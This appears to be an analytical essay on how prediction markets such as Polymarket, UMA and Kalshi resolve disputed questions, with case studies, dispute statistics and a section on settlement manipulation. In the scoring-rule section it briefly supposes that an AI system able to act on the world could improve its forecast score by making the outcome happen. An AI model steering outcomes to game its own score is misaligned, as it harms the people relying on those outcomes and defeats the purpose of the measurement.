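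Voters who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much proof a Yes vote requires. Suppose two voters both think there is a 60% chance that Barron was involved. One applies the written standard and votes Yes. The other votes No because they feel a market shouldn't declare something about a named person on such thin evidence, which is a higher bar than the criteria set. But a third voter who gives Shkreli's word almost no weight, and puts the chance at 30%, can correctly apply the written standard and vote No.

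UMA's voters chose No, but Polymarket then sided with the Yes holders, saying that Barron had been involved in some way. The Journal notes that Polymarket has rarely overruled UMA.

In the DJT case, Polymarket overrode a vote that a reasonable person could defend. Nine months later, the company said that the mineral market's result contradicted Polymarket's own clarification, but let the result stand. Traders could hardly have worked out from these two decisions when Polymarket would step in, even though their whole payout depended on it.

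### Did Cardi B perform?

The rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. She danced without a microphone on a front-porch set with the singers Karol G and Young Miko and the actors Jessica Alba and Pedro Pascal. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether she was singing along, while Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, describes her as mouthing the lyrics.

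Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on who would perform. Adams says about $57 million was tied to Cardi B, but that figure is the total for all possible performers on both platforms. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that a little over $5 million of Polymarket's total was on her and that Kalshi declined to give its figure.

Kalshi's rules were much longer than Polymarket's, and they made things worse. Next Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* quotes the rules, which required a person to appear on stage or in the broadcast, to perform, "including dancing", and to be either scheduled or a guest in another artist's performance. But a later list of what did not count as a performance included "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments".

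One Yes holder reconciled the two passages by arguing that they define different words. The first defines the verb "performs", which includes dancing. The second defines the noun "performance", which matters only for deciding whether the guest appeared in another artist's performance. On this reading, Bad Bunny's set was obviously a performance and Cardi B danced in it, so every condition was met.

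The No side could answer that a specific exclusion normally overrides a general definition. The rules also listed guest appearances that did count, and described them as ones where the guest "performs vocals or instruments", which would be unnecessary if dancing were enough. But the No reading makes the word "dancing" in the first passage almost redundant. The drafter seems to have included dancing in one place and excluded it in another.

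Kalshi paused trading and used a rule that lets it settle an ambiguous market at the last traded price. Yes holders got 26 cents per contract and No holders got 74. Kalshi also said in its notice that celebrities who danced in the background without visibly singing or playing had not performed. So it seems to have accepted the No side's reading of the text for other people on the porch, but to have found Cardi B's case unclear because she may have been singing.

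Polymarket's criteria required only that she perform "live and in person" during the show. The main source for resolution was footage of the show, and a consensus of credible reporting could also be used. The criteria did not exclude dancers, so the ordinary meaning of "perform" had more weight, and a dancer in a halftime show is normally a performer. Polymarket resolved the market Yes and paid the full dollar.

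Two contracts with nearly the same title therefore paid very different amounts. A trader who held one Yes contract on Kalshi and one No contract on Polymarket, assuming that one of them had to pay $1, would have received 26 cents in total. A trader with the opposite pair would have received $1.74.

Settling at the last price was also circular. Once the show was over, the price reflected what traders thought Kalshi would decide rather than whether Cardi B would appear, and Kalshi then used that price as its decision. Anyone who expected this could have tried to move the price just before the pause.

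One Yes holder complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, and asked for about $3,700. According to Adams, the commission replied that prediction markets follow their own rulebooks, which the commission doesn't write.

### Error, disagreement or manipulation?

Error and manipulation are different, and either can occur without the other. An answer is a plain error if no reasonable reading of the criteria supports it. Manipulation occurs when someone votes for an answer they don't believe, or gets others to do so, because it pays. Losing traders tend to call every bad result manipulation, while platforms tend to dismiss every complaint as resentment over losing.

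Of the five disputes, only the mineral deal was clearly resolved wrongly. The argument from February had a basis in the word "agrees", but UMA's voters had already rejected it, and Polymarket said that no deal had been confirmed. Astral Codex Ten reaches the same conclusion and regards the suit market as an honest case of ambiguous rules. The timing and sudden reversal make it reasonable to suspect manipulation in the mineral case, but this is unproven, since the detailed story comes from a trader and CoinDesk doesn't connect the large wallet to any winning bet.

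In the suit dispute, the evidence suggests that people could reasonably disagree, because the criteria could be read in two ways. Voters chose the same reading three times by almost identical margins, which counts against the idea that somebody took control of the vote at the last minute. Large holders may still have had bets on No, and such a conflict of interest is worth worrying about even when the answer is defensible.

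People could also reasonably disagree about the Hezbollah market, though the Yes side had the stronger argument if "ceasefire" means a halt in fighting rather than a signed agreement. The 87% vote adds little evidence because voters are paid to agree with one another. However, no reports show that anyone in this vote went against their own view of the truce.

The DJT market is harder to classify because it never became public whether Barron Trump was involved. If he was, UMA's answer was false, but it could still have been a fair judgment of the evidence voters had. Polymarket's answer could be defended in the same way. Both decisions look more like reasonable disagreement than error, and there is no good evidence that either was manipulated.

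In the Cardi B markets, Kalshi and Polymarket could both be right, since they asked different questions under the same name. But Kalshi clearly made a drafting error before anyone placed a bet, because its rules both counted dancing and excluded it.

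## May a platform clarify the rules after betting has begun?

Traders and forecasters sometimes discover, while a question is still open, that it has two reasonable readings. The platform can issue a clarification stating how it will read the criteria, or it can say nothing until the question resolves. If it says nothing, two groups keep forecasting different questions under the same title, and newcomers join one group or the other without knowing it. A clarification, however, moves money or points from one group to the other.

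Suppose a Yes contract would be worth 90 cents under one reading and 20 cents under the other, and traders think the platform is equally likely to choose either. They will pay about 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 cents. A clarification moves the price to 90 or 20 cents, so each contract gains or loses 35 cents although nothing has happened in the world. Staying silent only delays this transfer until resolution, and more people buy at 55 cents in the meantime. A platform that waits may also learn what happened before it chooses a reading, and it then knows whom its choice will pay.

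### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, buys and holds bitcoin, and for years it refused to sell any. Then its executive chairman, Michael Saylor, said on an earnings call that it would probably sell some to pay a dividend, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026).

Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether MicroStrategy would sell any of its bitcoin, each with a different deadline. According to Cross (2026), in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, a market would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the market's title, and No otherwise. The primary source for resolution was information from the company and on-chain data, meaning transactions visible on the public bitcoin ledger. The secondary source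 was a consensus of credible reporting.

On June 1, 2026, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. This was a tiny part of its 843,706 bitcoin, but the market's question covered a sale of any size. The price of Yes in the May 31 market rose from about 10 cents to about 80 cents, according to Galaxy (2026), a crypto company that said it held Yes contracts. By then hardly anyone doubted that the sale had happened, so the price stayed about 20 cents below the $1 payout mostly because traders were unsure how the market would resolve.

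Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, noticed that the market was still open and bought thousands of Yes contracts. At 1 p.m. New York time, Polymarket added a note to the market page saying that neither the company, nor on-chain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell below one cent within seconds, and Guo lost $35,000. Mint reports that 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on Yes before the note made their bets nearly worthless.

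### The date of the sale or the date of the news

Yes holders thought the question was about the sale itself. The criteria set a deadline for selling but not for announcing a sale. The criteria also named the company's information as the main source, and the company's filing dated the sale before the deadline. Guo wrote that the rule did not depend on "whether the world discovered it by May 31".

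Traders holding No shares thought the question was about what the named sources had established by the deadline. At midnight there was no filing and no news report of a sale. A few days earlier, a trader called willo2, who says he lost $500,000, had seen the company move about $30 million of bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Coinbase, but a transfer to an exchange isn't yet a sale.

According to Mint, experienced traders also noted that Polymarket had previously declined to consider information released after a market's cutoff. They argued that some bets might never be fully settled if late information could always change the answer.

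A written deadline for evidence would address the reasonable worry about endless bets, and it can be later than the deadline for the event. Markets on official statistics, such as April's unemployment rate, routinely accept evidence that arrives after the period in question. The StarCraft bettors had a clause for late news, and a similar one could have given Strategy a week to file.

The precedent also gave little notice to traders who didn't already know about it. Galaxy says Polymarket's precedents are in community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen. The 80-cent price suggests that most people trading that morning didn't expect the precedent to apply.

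The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) mentions that the June 30 and December 31 markets in the same series resolved Yes without a dispute. This doesn't help either side, because the sale had happened and become public before those deadlines, which made the answer Yes on both readings.

Willo2 argued that if Polymarket had required confirmation by May 31, it would have closed the market that night. But Polymarket keeps trading open while people dispute an answer, and Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that someone had already proposed No before traders noticed the filing. Willo2 also suspected that Polymarket had left the market open so that well-connected traders could sell to people reacting to the news. He based this on the timing, which a slow response by the platform would explain equally well.

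Polymarket promises in its documentation that clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Galaxy had money on Yes, but the wording supports its view that the note changed the rules retroactively. Thirteen hours after the deadline, when the sale was already public, Polymarket added a condition that decided the market. Still, the precedent shows that Polymarket didn't simply invent the No reading that afternoon.

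### The vote and the lawsuit

On June 3, UMA's token holders chose No with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). In principle, they could have rejected Polymarket's reading. According to Crypto Valley Journal, they could vote No if they thought the announcement mattered, Yes if they thought the sale mattered, or "too early" if they found the rules too vague.

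But the vote is weak evidence that No was the better reading, because UMA rewards voters for matching the majority and the note made the majority easy to predict. Willo2 said before the vote that the voters had no choice but to ratify the note.

Polymarket officially presents its clarifications as context for voters. Galaxy claims that voters treat them as binding in practice and have never overturned one. The второй claim is doubtful, since Polymarket told users that the vote on the Ukrainian mineral deal had gone against its clarification. But that case was unusual because a Polymarket employee reportedly stepped in only two minutes before voting ended. A clarification that voters see two days in advance probably has much more influence.

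A month later, on July 3, William Wood and Thomas Bush, who had held Yes contracts, sued Polymarket's companies, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and its chief marketing officer in the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. They allege breach of contract, bad faith and deceptive advertising, and want the $1 that each of their contracts would have paid, among other damages. Polymarket had not publicly responded when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) appeared.

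The plaintiffs also dispute that UMA decided the outcome independently. They allege that Polymarket drafted the rules, ran the interface, posted the clarification, kept trading open and accepted the result, according to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* (2026). They still have to prove their claims. If the case gets that far, the court may have to decide whether the clarification interpreted the traders' contract or amended it.

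### Who officially leads Venezuela?

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to jail in New York. Kalshi then let people bet on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on June 1. For months, prices strongly favored Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president, while a minority of traders backed Maduro.

On March 16, a trader called lk6969 wrote on Kalshi's Discord forum that they had found "a serious mispricing opportunity". The next day, lk6969 told a Kalshi team member there that it wasn't clear who would meet the contract's definition of an official leader. On April 15, Kalshi clarified that if the contract expired that day, Maduro would win, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognized him as the "constitutional president". Maduro contracts surged and Rodríguez contracts crashed.

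Aharon Diveroli, an investor in Miami who lost money on Rodríguez, told Mint that the clarification was "against logic". Most people would probably say that a man in a New York jail wasn't leading Venezuela. But the question said "officially", and a country's institutions can recognize one person as president while another governs.

Traders can profit from a gap like this without special knowledge of Venezuela. Suppose Maduro contracts cost 10 cents, and a trader who has read the rules closely thinks there is a 30% chance that Kalshi will decide in Maduro's favor. The trader gains 90 cents if Kalshi does and loses 10 cents if it doesn't, so the expected profit is 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 10 = 20 cents per contract. The trader can think Kalshi will probably choose Rodríguez and still have a good bet. Reporting the ambiguity after buying can also let the trader profit sooner, since a favorable clarification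 raises the price long before the contract expires.

Kalshi's spokeswoman denied that traders can benefit from their own reports in this way. She said the company reviews each issue purely under its existing rules, and that traders "have no way of predicting the outcome of a clarification". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Kalshi only applies rules that are already public, someone who studies them should be able to predict the outcome better than the average trader. As the example shows, the trader only needs to estimate the outcome's chances better than the market does.

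None of this means that lk6969 did anything wrong. The Discord messages suggest that traders who hoped to profit encouraged the clarification, but the messages don't establish that lk6969's report caused it or how much lk6969 made. Platforms also ask users to report ambiguities early. Polymarket's bounties for finding flaws are a safer reward than trading profits, because a bounty pays the same whichever reading the platform adopts, while a trader with a position has a reason to argue for one reading.

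Kalshi issued the clarification 29 days after lk6969 raised the issue. During that time, people who read the forum knew about a risk that most buyers of Rodríguez contracts probably didn't. Even if Kalshi needed a month to decide, it could have removed much of that advantage by promptly telling all traders that the definition was under review.

The clarification came 47 days before the date in the question, so traders had time to adjust, and Venezuelan institutions could still have recognized somebody else. In the Strategy market, however, the vote was the only thing left to forecast after the note.

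### 1,549 clarifications

Polymarket posts its clarifications publicly on the blockchain. Nechepurenko collected those for 185,550 questions up to November 30, 2025, and counted 1,549 by the markets' creators, on 1,350 questions, or about 0.7% of the total.

Nechepurenko then compared the time of each clarification with the steps of UMA's process, from the request for an answer to its settlement. Because a dispute can lead to a new request, some clarifications are linked to more than one request, and the 1,549 clarifications produce 1,711 links.

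| When the clarification came | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before the first proposal | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a dispute or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After a proposal in a later round | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the oracle settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

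On Polymarket's newer contracts, the request is made when the market opens, so the 83% doesn't show that Polymarket usually changes the rules once it knows the answer. If a market about the first half of the year opens on January 1, a clarification on January 5, when nobody knows the outcome, is routine maintenance. A clarification on July 1, when everyone knows the outcome but nobody has proposed an answer yet, could be a retroactive change. Both come after the request and before the first proposal.

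To separate these cases, someone would have to find out when each question's outcome became known. The blockchain doesn't record this, and Nechepurenko doesn't measure it for any question.

The 83% might not include a note like the one in the Strategy market. If someone had already proposed No before traders noticed the filing, as Protos reports, that note came after the first proposal. A search for retroactive changes could reasonably start with the last four rows of the table, which contain only 227 of the links (13%). These links don't prove that the rules changed, because people often propose answers too early, and a clarification can follow a proposal but still come before the event. Nechepurenko also warns that the 51 clarifications after settlement don't show that anyone altered an answer the oracle had already given.

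### Metaculus' fairness test

Metaculus decides whether to clarify an open question mainly by asking what would be fair to forecasters. Its policy considers a clarification most appropriate in three situations:

- the question hasn't been open for long;
- its criteria are inconsistent or conflict with one another;
- the clarification adds detail where there was none, without substantially changing the meaning.

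Otherwise, Metaculus often has to resolve the question as Ambiguous or annul it.

When a clarification comes matters because Metaculus' scores build up day by day. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves No. A forecaster who misreads it says 90% until a clarification and 10% afterward. These forecasts have Baseline scores of −232 and +85, so the total is about +69 if the clarification comes after five days and about −216 if it comes after 95. The misreading therefore lowers the forecaster's score only a little if the clarification comes early and the forecaster notices it.

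Traders in a prediction market don't get the same protection. Someone who buys Yes at 90 cents and then learns that it is worth 10 cents has lost 80 cents, whether the clarification comes on day 5 or day 95. Clarifying early still helps, mostly because fewer people have bought the wrong contract by then.

The Strategy note was a bad clarification by Metaculus' standards. Polymarket issued it after the deadline, and the criteria contained no contradiction. They didn't cover late evidence, so the note did add detail, but the price of Yes fell from about 80 cents to less than one cent, which suggests that the note substantially changed their meaning. For the closely related problem of questions that ask when something will happen, Metaculus by default uses the date the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence comes later. Applying this default to Strategy would favor Yes.

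The Venezuela clarification is harder to judge. The definition of an official leader had a real gap, and time remained before June 1. But the market had been open for months and the prices almost reversed, so Metaculus might have annulled the question instead. Annulment would have spared people like Diveroli but also taken away the gains of traders who had correctly predicted how Kalshi would apply its rules.

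Galaxy proposes a stricter policy for prediction markets. Platforms would fix the criteria when they list a market, label it as being about either an event or its confirmation, and never change that standard after people have bet. The label is a good idea and would have settled the Strategy dispute in advance. A complete ban on later changes works less well for gaps that nobody foresaw, because the resolver still has to fill them, and without a clarification traders would learn the resolver's reading only at the end.

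### "Settlement ambiguity" as grounds for a ban

In June 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a broad set of rules for prediction markets. According to Mint, it listed "settlement ambiguity" as one potential reason for prohibiting a contract. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) gives June 12 as the date the proposal was published in the Federal Register. Exchanges don't have to follow the proposed rules unless the commission adopts them.

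A rule like this would make it more important for the exchange to draft contracts carefully before a market opens. It would be easiest to apply to contracts that contradict themselves, such as Kalshi's on Cardi B. The flaw in the Strategy contract would have been much harder to catch, because "sells any of its Bitcoin" looks precise. The problem became obvious only when the sale and its disclosure fell on opposite sides of midnight. Almost any contract could turn out to have such a gap, so the commission would have to decide how much ambiguity to allow.

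The rule could also discourage useful clarifications. An exchange that issues one admits that its contract was unclear, and it may prefer to stay silent if that admission could lead to a ban.

The rule would cover products like Kalshi's Venezuela contract, because the CFTC oversees Kalshi. It probably wouldn't cover the Strategy market, because that ran on Polymarket's international platform, outside the company's regulated US exchange.

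## How often are resolutions disputed, and how sound are the decisions?

Published dispute rates for Polymarket differ by a factor of five, even though its contracts record each dispute on a public blockchain, where researchers can count them. Press coverage of prediction markets can make disputes look common because it tends to focus on fights like the one over Strategy's bitcoin sale.

### Counting disputes

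Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes up to the end of November 2025. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, a dataset that links Polymarket's markets, trades and resolutions, counted 4,334 up to September 2026. Another part of their work gives an older figure of 2,358 disputed markets, probably up to early 2026. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a finding by Betmoar, a trading tool for Polymarket users, that disputes in 2026 had already passed the total for all of 2025.

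| Period | Disputed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 30, 2025 | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposed answers | 1.0% |
| Probably up to early 2026 | 2,358 markets | Markets settled through UMA | Under 1% |
| January to mid-May 2026 | More than 1,150 bets | Not given | Not given |
| Not given (Polymarket's figure) | Contracts that led to a UMA vote | All contracts | 0.2% |
| Up to September 1, 2026 | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposed answers | 0.2% |

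The number of disputes rose but the rate fell, because Polymarket added markets much faster than traders disputed them. If the first and last rows cover the same kinds of contracts, there were about 2,730 disputes and 1.96 million proposals between December 2025 and August 2026, a rate of 0.14%.

Many of the new markets were probably easy to resolve. Jia and colleagues count about 357,000 markets on sports and 243,000 on crypto, but only 47,000 on politics. Most of the crypto markets are bets on whether a price will reach a certain level or end up in a certain range, so there is little to dispute.

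Restricting who can propose an answer may also have reduced disputes. In Nechepurenko's data, traders disputed 2.6% of first proposals on one of Polymarket's older contracts and 0.26% on the newest, which uses the managed oracle. But the two contracts handled different markets in different years, and it's unclear how many of the newer markets had this restriction.

Polymarket's 0.2% figure is hard to check because it could count every dispute or only those after a market's first restart, when the token holders' answer is binding. Of the 1,604 disputes up to November 2025, 253 came after a first restart, equal to about 0.14% of the questions in the data. The company's figure is close to that share, but it also matches the rate for all disputes up to September 2026.

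All of these rates give every market the same weight, so the market on Zelensky's suit, with $242 million in trading volume, counts as much as one that hardly anybody traded. The rates therefore don't measure how much of the money on Polymarket depends on disputed decisions.

### What the votes decided

Liu and colleagues classified 1,792 of their 3,323 UMA votes (54%) as "too early", 823 as Yes, 640 as No and 68 as "unknown". They treat the "too early" results as harmless corrections of timing. In these cases the oracle worked as intended, which suggests that many disputes have little to do with manipulation or unclear wording.

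But some "too early" votes settle disagreements about meaning. In the suit market, the first two votes ended in "too early" because voters didn't count Zelensky's outfit as a suit. One of Polymarket's most bitter disputes about wording therefore adds two votes to the "timing" category and one to No. The true share of disputes that are about timing is probably below 54%, but finding out how far below would require reading the cases.

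The Yes and No results are also hard to interpret because they don't show which answer the proposer gave. A Yes result could mean that voters rejected a mistaken No or upheld a correct Yes against a trader who was stalling.

Only 2% of votes ended in "unknown", the answer that splits the payout. Perhaps few disputed markets are truly ambiguous, but voters who choose "unknown" also risk part of their stake, which is why the pooled voting service UMA.rocks gave up on a 50–50 payout in the suit market. Some ambiguous markets have probably ended in Yes or No because voters expected others to choose that answer.

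### Voters with bets

The Wall Street Journal compared UMA's voting records with Polymarket accounts over the year to May 2026. It could link at least 60% of active voters directly to an account. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the market they were voting on.

The true numbers could be higher, since this kind of search would miss a voter who bets from a separate, unconnected wallet. But a dispute counts as conflicted even if the only voter with a bet had a few dollars at stake and a tiny share of the tokens. The Journal's figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how many votes came from people with bets, or how many of those people voted for the side they had bet on.

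UMA's foundation says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation. That is some evidence against manipulation, because the votes and most of the bets are public and angry traders have been searching them for years. But the blockchain doesn't record why people voted as they did, so nobody can tell from it whether a voter dishonestly supported their own bet or had bet on the answer they believed.

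One voter, "Scout", has openly defended betting on disputed markets while voting on them, which he told the Journal he did routinely. He sat on the committee that decides how UMA.rocks votes until it fired him in late April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. He said the choice was "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with one do proper research.

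UMA's reward for voting with the majority is small, so a trader with $50,000 at stake has a much better reason to read the rules closely. If the trader researches the question first, concludes that Yes is right, and then buys Yes, an honest vote also supports their bet.

The argument works less well for someone who bet before the dispute began. Suppose a trader holds $50,000 of Yes contracts, then discovers through careful research that the answer should be No. The contracts will be worthless if the market resolves No, so the trader has a financial reason to vote Yes anyway. Even a trader who researched the question before betting has a reason to ignore evidence that comes up later in the debate.

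A stake also rewards research into how the vote will go, which may differ from the correct answer. UMA.rocks supplied about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders watch it for signs of how everyone else will vote. A committee member who knows its decision early has valuable information, whether or not the decision is right, and has time to use it because trading usually continues through a dispute. In the markets that Jia and colleagues examined, the first new trade came a median of one hour after the dispute began, and trading was heaviest at around seven hours.

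Others have suggested alternatives to Scout's two options. Liu and colleagues' protocol, for example, would pay voters to check the evidence. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks Polymarket should decide disputes itself, as its staff did until early 2022.

### A few large wallets

In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes, according to the Journal. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%. Since an answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win, 13 wallets acting together could have decided any market, and five could have blocked any answer.

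Other counts are lower. In the suit dispute, the ten largest voters held about 30% of the average vote. The figures come from different dates, and the number of tokens voted changes each time.

One owner can also split their tokens among several wallets, which makes control look more dispersed than it is. A pooled service such as UMA.rocks holds tokens that belong to many people, but a single committee decides how to vote with them, so it makes sense to count them together when judging who controls a result.

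Concentrated voting power makes collusion easier but does not prove that it happened. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026) warns that a small group could sway outcomes if voting power becomes too concentrated or too few people take part.

Far more markets depend on the people who propose answers, and this group is concentrated too. Nechepurenko found that, on contracts that use the managed oracle, one address made 66% of all proposals in September 2025 and the most active address made 45% in November. Disputes were less concentrated, with 39 addresses filing the 64 disputes in November. But no other address disputed any of the more than 27,000 proposals made that month.

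### Agreement and accuracy

Nechepurenko also compared the first proposed answer on these contracts with the final one. They matched in 99.76% of settled cases in September 2025, 99.83% in October and 99.90% in November. These rates don't measure accuracy, because an undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final answer and counts as a match even if it is wrong. The roughly 85 mismatches over the three months are only the cases where a challenge led to a different answer.

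Whether anyone challenges a wrong answer depends on the money involved. Suppose a trader would gain G dollars if a dispute succeeded and lose the usual $750 bond if it failed. Ignoring any reward for winning the dispute, it is worth trying if the chance of success is more than

750 / (G + 750).

With $100 at stake, the trader would need to be more than 88% sure of winning, but with $10,000 at stake, a 7% chance is enough. Errors in small markets can go unchallenged because correcting them doesn't pay, while traders in large markets may dispute answers that they think are probably right. The dispute rate could therefore be higher or lower than the error rate, and it could change just because markets got bigger.

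At least 89,000 resolved markets in Jia and colleagues' data had no trading volume, so no trader would have lost money if the answer was wrong. Wrong answers would still matter to anyone who uses the recorded answers as data.

Unnoticed errors could outnumber the disputed cases. If 0.2% of the undisputed proposals up to September 2026 were wrong, there would be about 4,200 errors, almost as many as all the disputes on record. Nobody knows whether the real rate is higher or lower.

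Disputed markets are at least reviewed, but because UMA pays voters to agree with one another, even a 95% majority doesn't show that their decision was right. If a language model matched UMA's answers every time, that wouldn't show that its answers were right either.

In some markets no available answer is correct. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of price differences on Polymarket, mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. Officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's structure let only one of them resolve as true. It would be unfair to blame the resolver for an error that the market's design made unavoidable.

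### What an independent audit would need

An audit would have to include undisputed markets, chosen at random. If auditors checked 3,000 answers and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. Even an error rate just below 0.1% would mean about 2,100 errors among 2.1 million answers. Disputed markets are so rare that a random 3,000 would include only about six, so auditors would want to sample them separately. They would also want a separate sample of markets with a lot of money in them.

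The work needn't be expensive. Having three people review each of 3,000 markets would cost $36,000 at Liu and colleagues' highest estimate of $4 for a 20-minute check. Old markets would probably take longer, because the evidence is harder to recover. Nechepurenko recovered the original rules for all 185,550 questions up to November 2025, along with 1,570 later updates, so auditors could usually see which wording applied at a given time. But the rules link to pages on 818 web domains, and there is generally no saved copy of those pages from the time.

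To tell whether a proposal was too early, auditors would also need to know when each answer became available, which the blockchain doesn't record. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules, not by when the market resolved. An audit could use the same method, but it wouldn't settle cases like Strategy's, where the dispute is over whether the report's date matters.

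The reviewers should have no bets and shouldn't see the recorded answer, the vote or the price. They should also be able to say that the rules support more than one answer. If three careful reviewers disagree about the suit market, the audit should record an ambiguous question rather than an error by UMA's voters.

To test for manipulation, auditors would need to identify each wallet's owner and what each voter stood to gain. They could then remove the votes of people with bets and see whether the result changes. In the Hezbollah market, voters cast 87% of the tokens for Yes. If voters with bets on Yes had held 40% of all the tokens in the vote, removing their votes would have left Yes with 47 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 78%, still well above the threshold. This wouldn't rule out influence, since other voters may have chosen Yes only because they expected the large holders to.

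Such an audit could also test Scout's claim that voters with bets do better research. If they do, they should agree with the independent reviewers more often than other voters do. The most revealing cases would be those where the reviewers' answer would have cost the voter money.

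## What if someone changes the event or its source instead?

A trader with money on a question can influence the recorded answer at four points: the event, the source's report of it, the reading of the criteria, and the resolver. The argument over Zelensky's jacket was about the reading of the criteria, and an attacker who captures a token vote controls the resolver. Someone who changes the event or the source's report can succeed even when the criteria are clear and the resolver is honest, so an audit could find that every resolver applied the criteria correctly and still miss the manipulation.

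*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) quotes the US derivatives regulator's example of a citrus farmer who buys a weather contract to protect against a sudden freeze. Suppose the contract pays if a named weather station records a temperature below 0°C tonight. A contract holder can't make the whole county freeze, but could pack ice around the station's thermometer. The resolver would then follow the rule and pay out for a freeze that never happened. If the contract were instead on whether the farmer will start picking on Monday, the farmer could change the event itself by starting on Tuesday.

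When someone changes the outcome they bet on, other traders have no mistake to correct, because the manipulator's bet turns out to be right. Pushing a prediction market's price to mislead the people who read it is different. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of the research, those distortions tend to be brief and can even make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders profit by correcting them.

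### Making a forecast come true

Scoring rules can create the same problem without a market. Suppose an engineer forecasts whether her company's new product will ship on time, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will. If she reports 60%, her expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who honestly reports p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

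She can therefore improve her score by making the outcome more certain in either direction. If she makes sure the product ships on time, she can forecast 100% and get a perfect score. She can get the same score by making sure it is late and forecasting 0%, and delaying a product is usually easier than finishing one. The Brier score still rewards honest forecasts, but it also rewards her for changing the outcome. The same would be true for an AI system that could act on the world as well as forecast it.

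In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyzed markets whose traders are employees who can affect the outcome. A trader who holds N Yes contracts that each pay $1 and raises the chance of Yes by Δ gains N × Δ dollars on average. If other traders expect this, the price partly reflects the manipulation they expect.

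Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo looked for scoring methods without this flaw in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). The basic idea is to pay forecasters more when the outcome is the one the organizer wants. Suppose the company pays the engineer $100 × (1 − her Brier penalty), plus a bonus of $100 if the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so honesty is still best. Her expected pay is:

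| What she does | Pay for accuracy | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and reports 60% | $76 | $60 | $136 |
| Makes the product late and reports 0% | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Makes the product ship and reports 100% | $100 | $100 | $200 |

Without the bonus, sabotage would have paid $24 more than doing nothing. A smaller bonus doesn't always remove the incentive to sabotage. If the product had only a 10% chance of shipping on time and the bonus were $50, she would expect $96 from doing nothing and $100 from sabotage. The bonus has to be at least $100 to remove the incentive at every starting probability.

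The company also has to offer the bonus to every forecaster who might be able to delay the product. With 20 such forecasters, the bonuses could cost an extra $2,000. Shi and his coauthors proved that some such overpayment is unavoidable. In the worst case, the cost of preventing bad incentives, relative to an ordinary scoring method, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

A bonus for the desired answer can tempt people to falsify the record, because the company pays it on the recorded answer. An engineer who can't ship the product on time might be able to get someone to record that it shipped on time. Such a bonus also doesn't suit the many questions where the organizer has no preferred answer and wants forecasters to leave the outcome alone. A scoring rule that never rewarded interference in either direction would have to give honest forecasters the same expected score at every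 probability, so they would have no reason to work out the probability.

### Five-minute bitcoin markets

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a five-minute version of its automatic Up-or-Down markets on bitcoin. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. At first, Polymarket settled each contract by comparing one Chainlink price reading from the start of the window with one from the end. It now uses averages. In half of the windows, bitcoin moved by less than 0.07%, so a trader who was about to lose could sometimes win by buying or selling enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to move the price.

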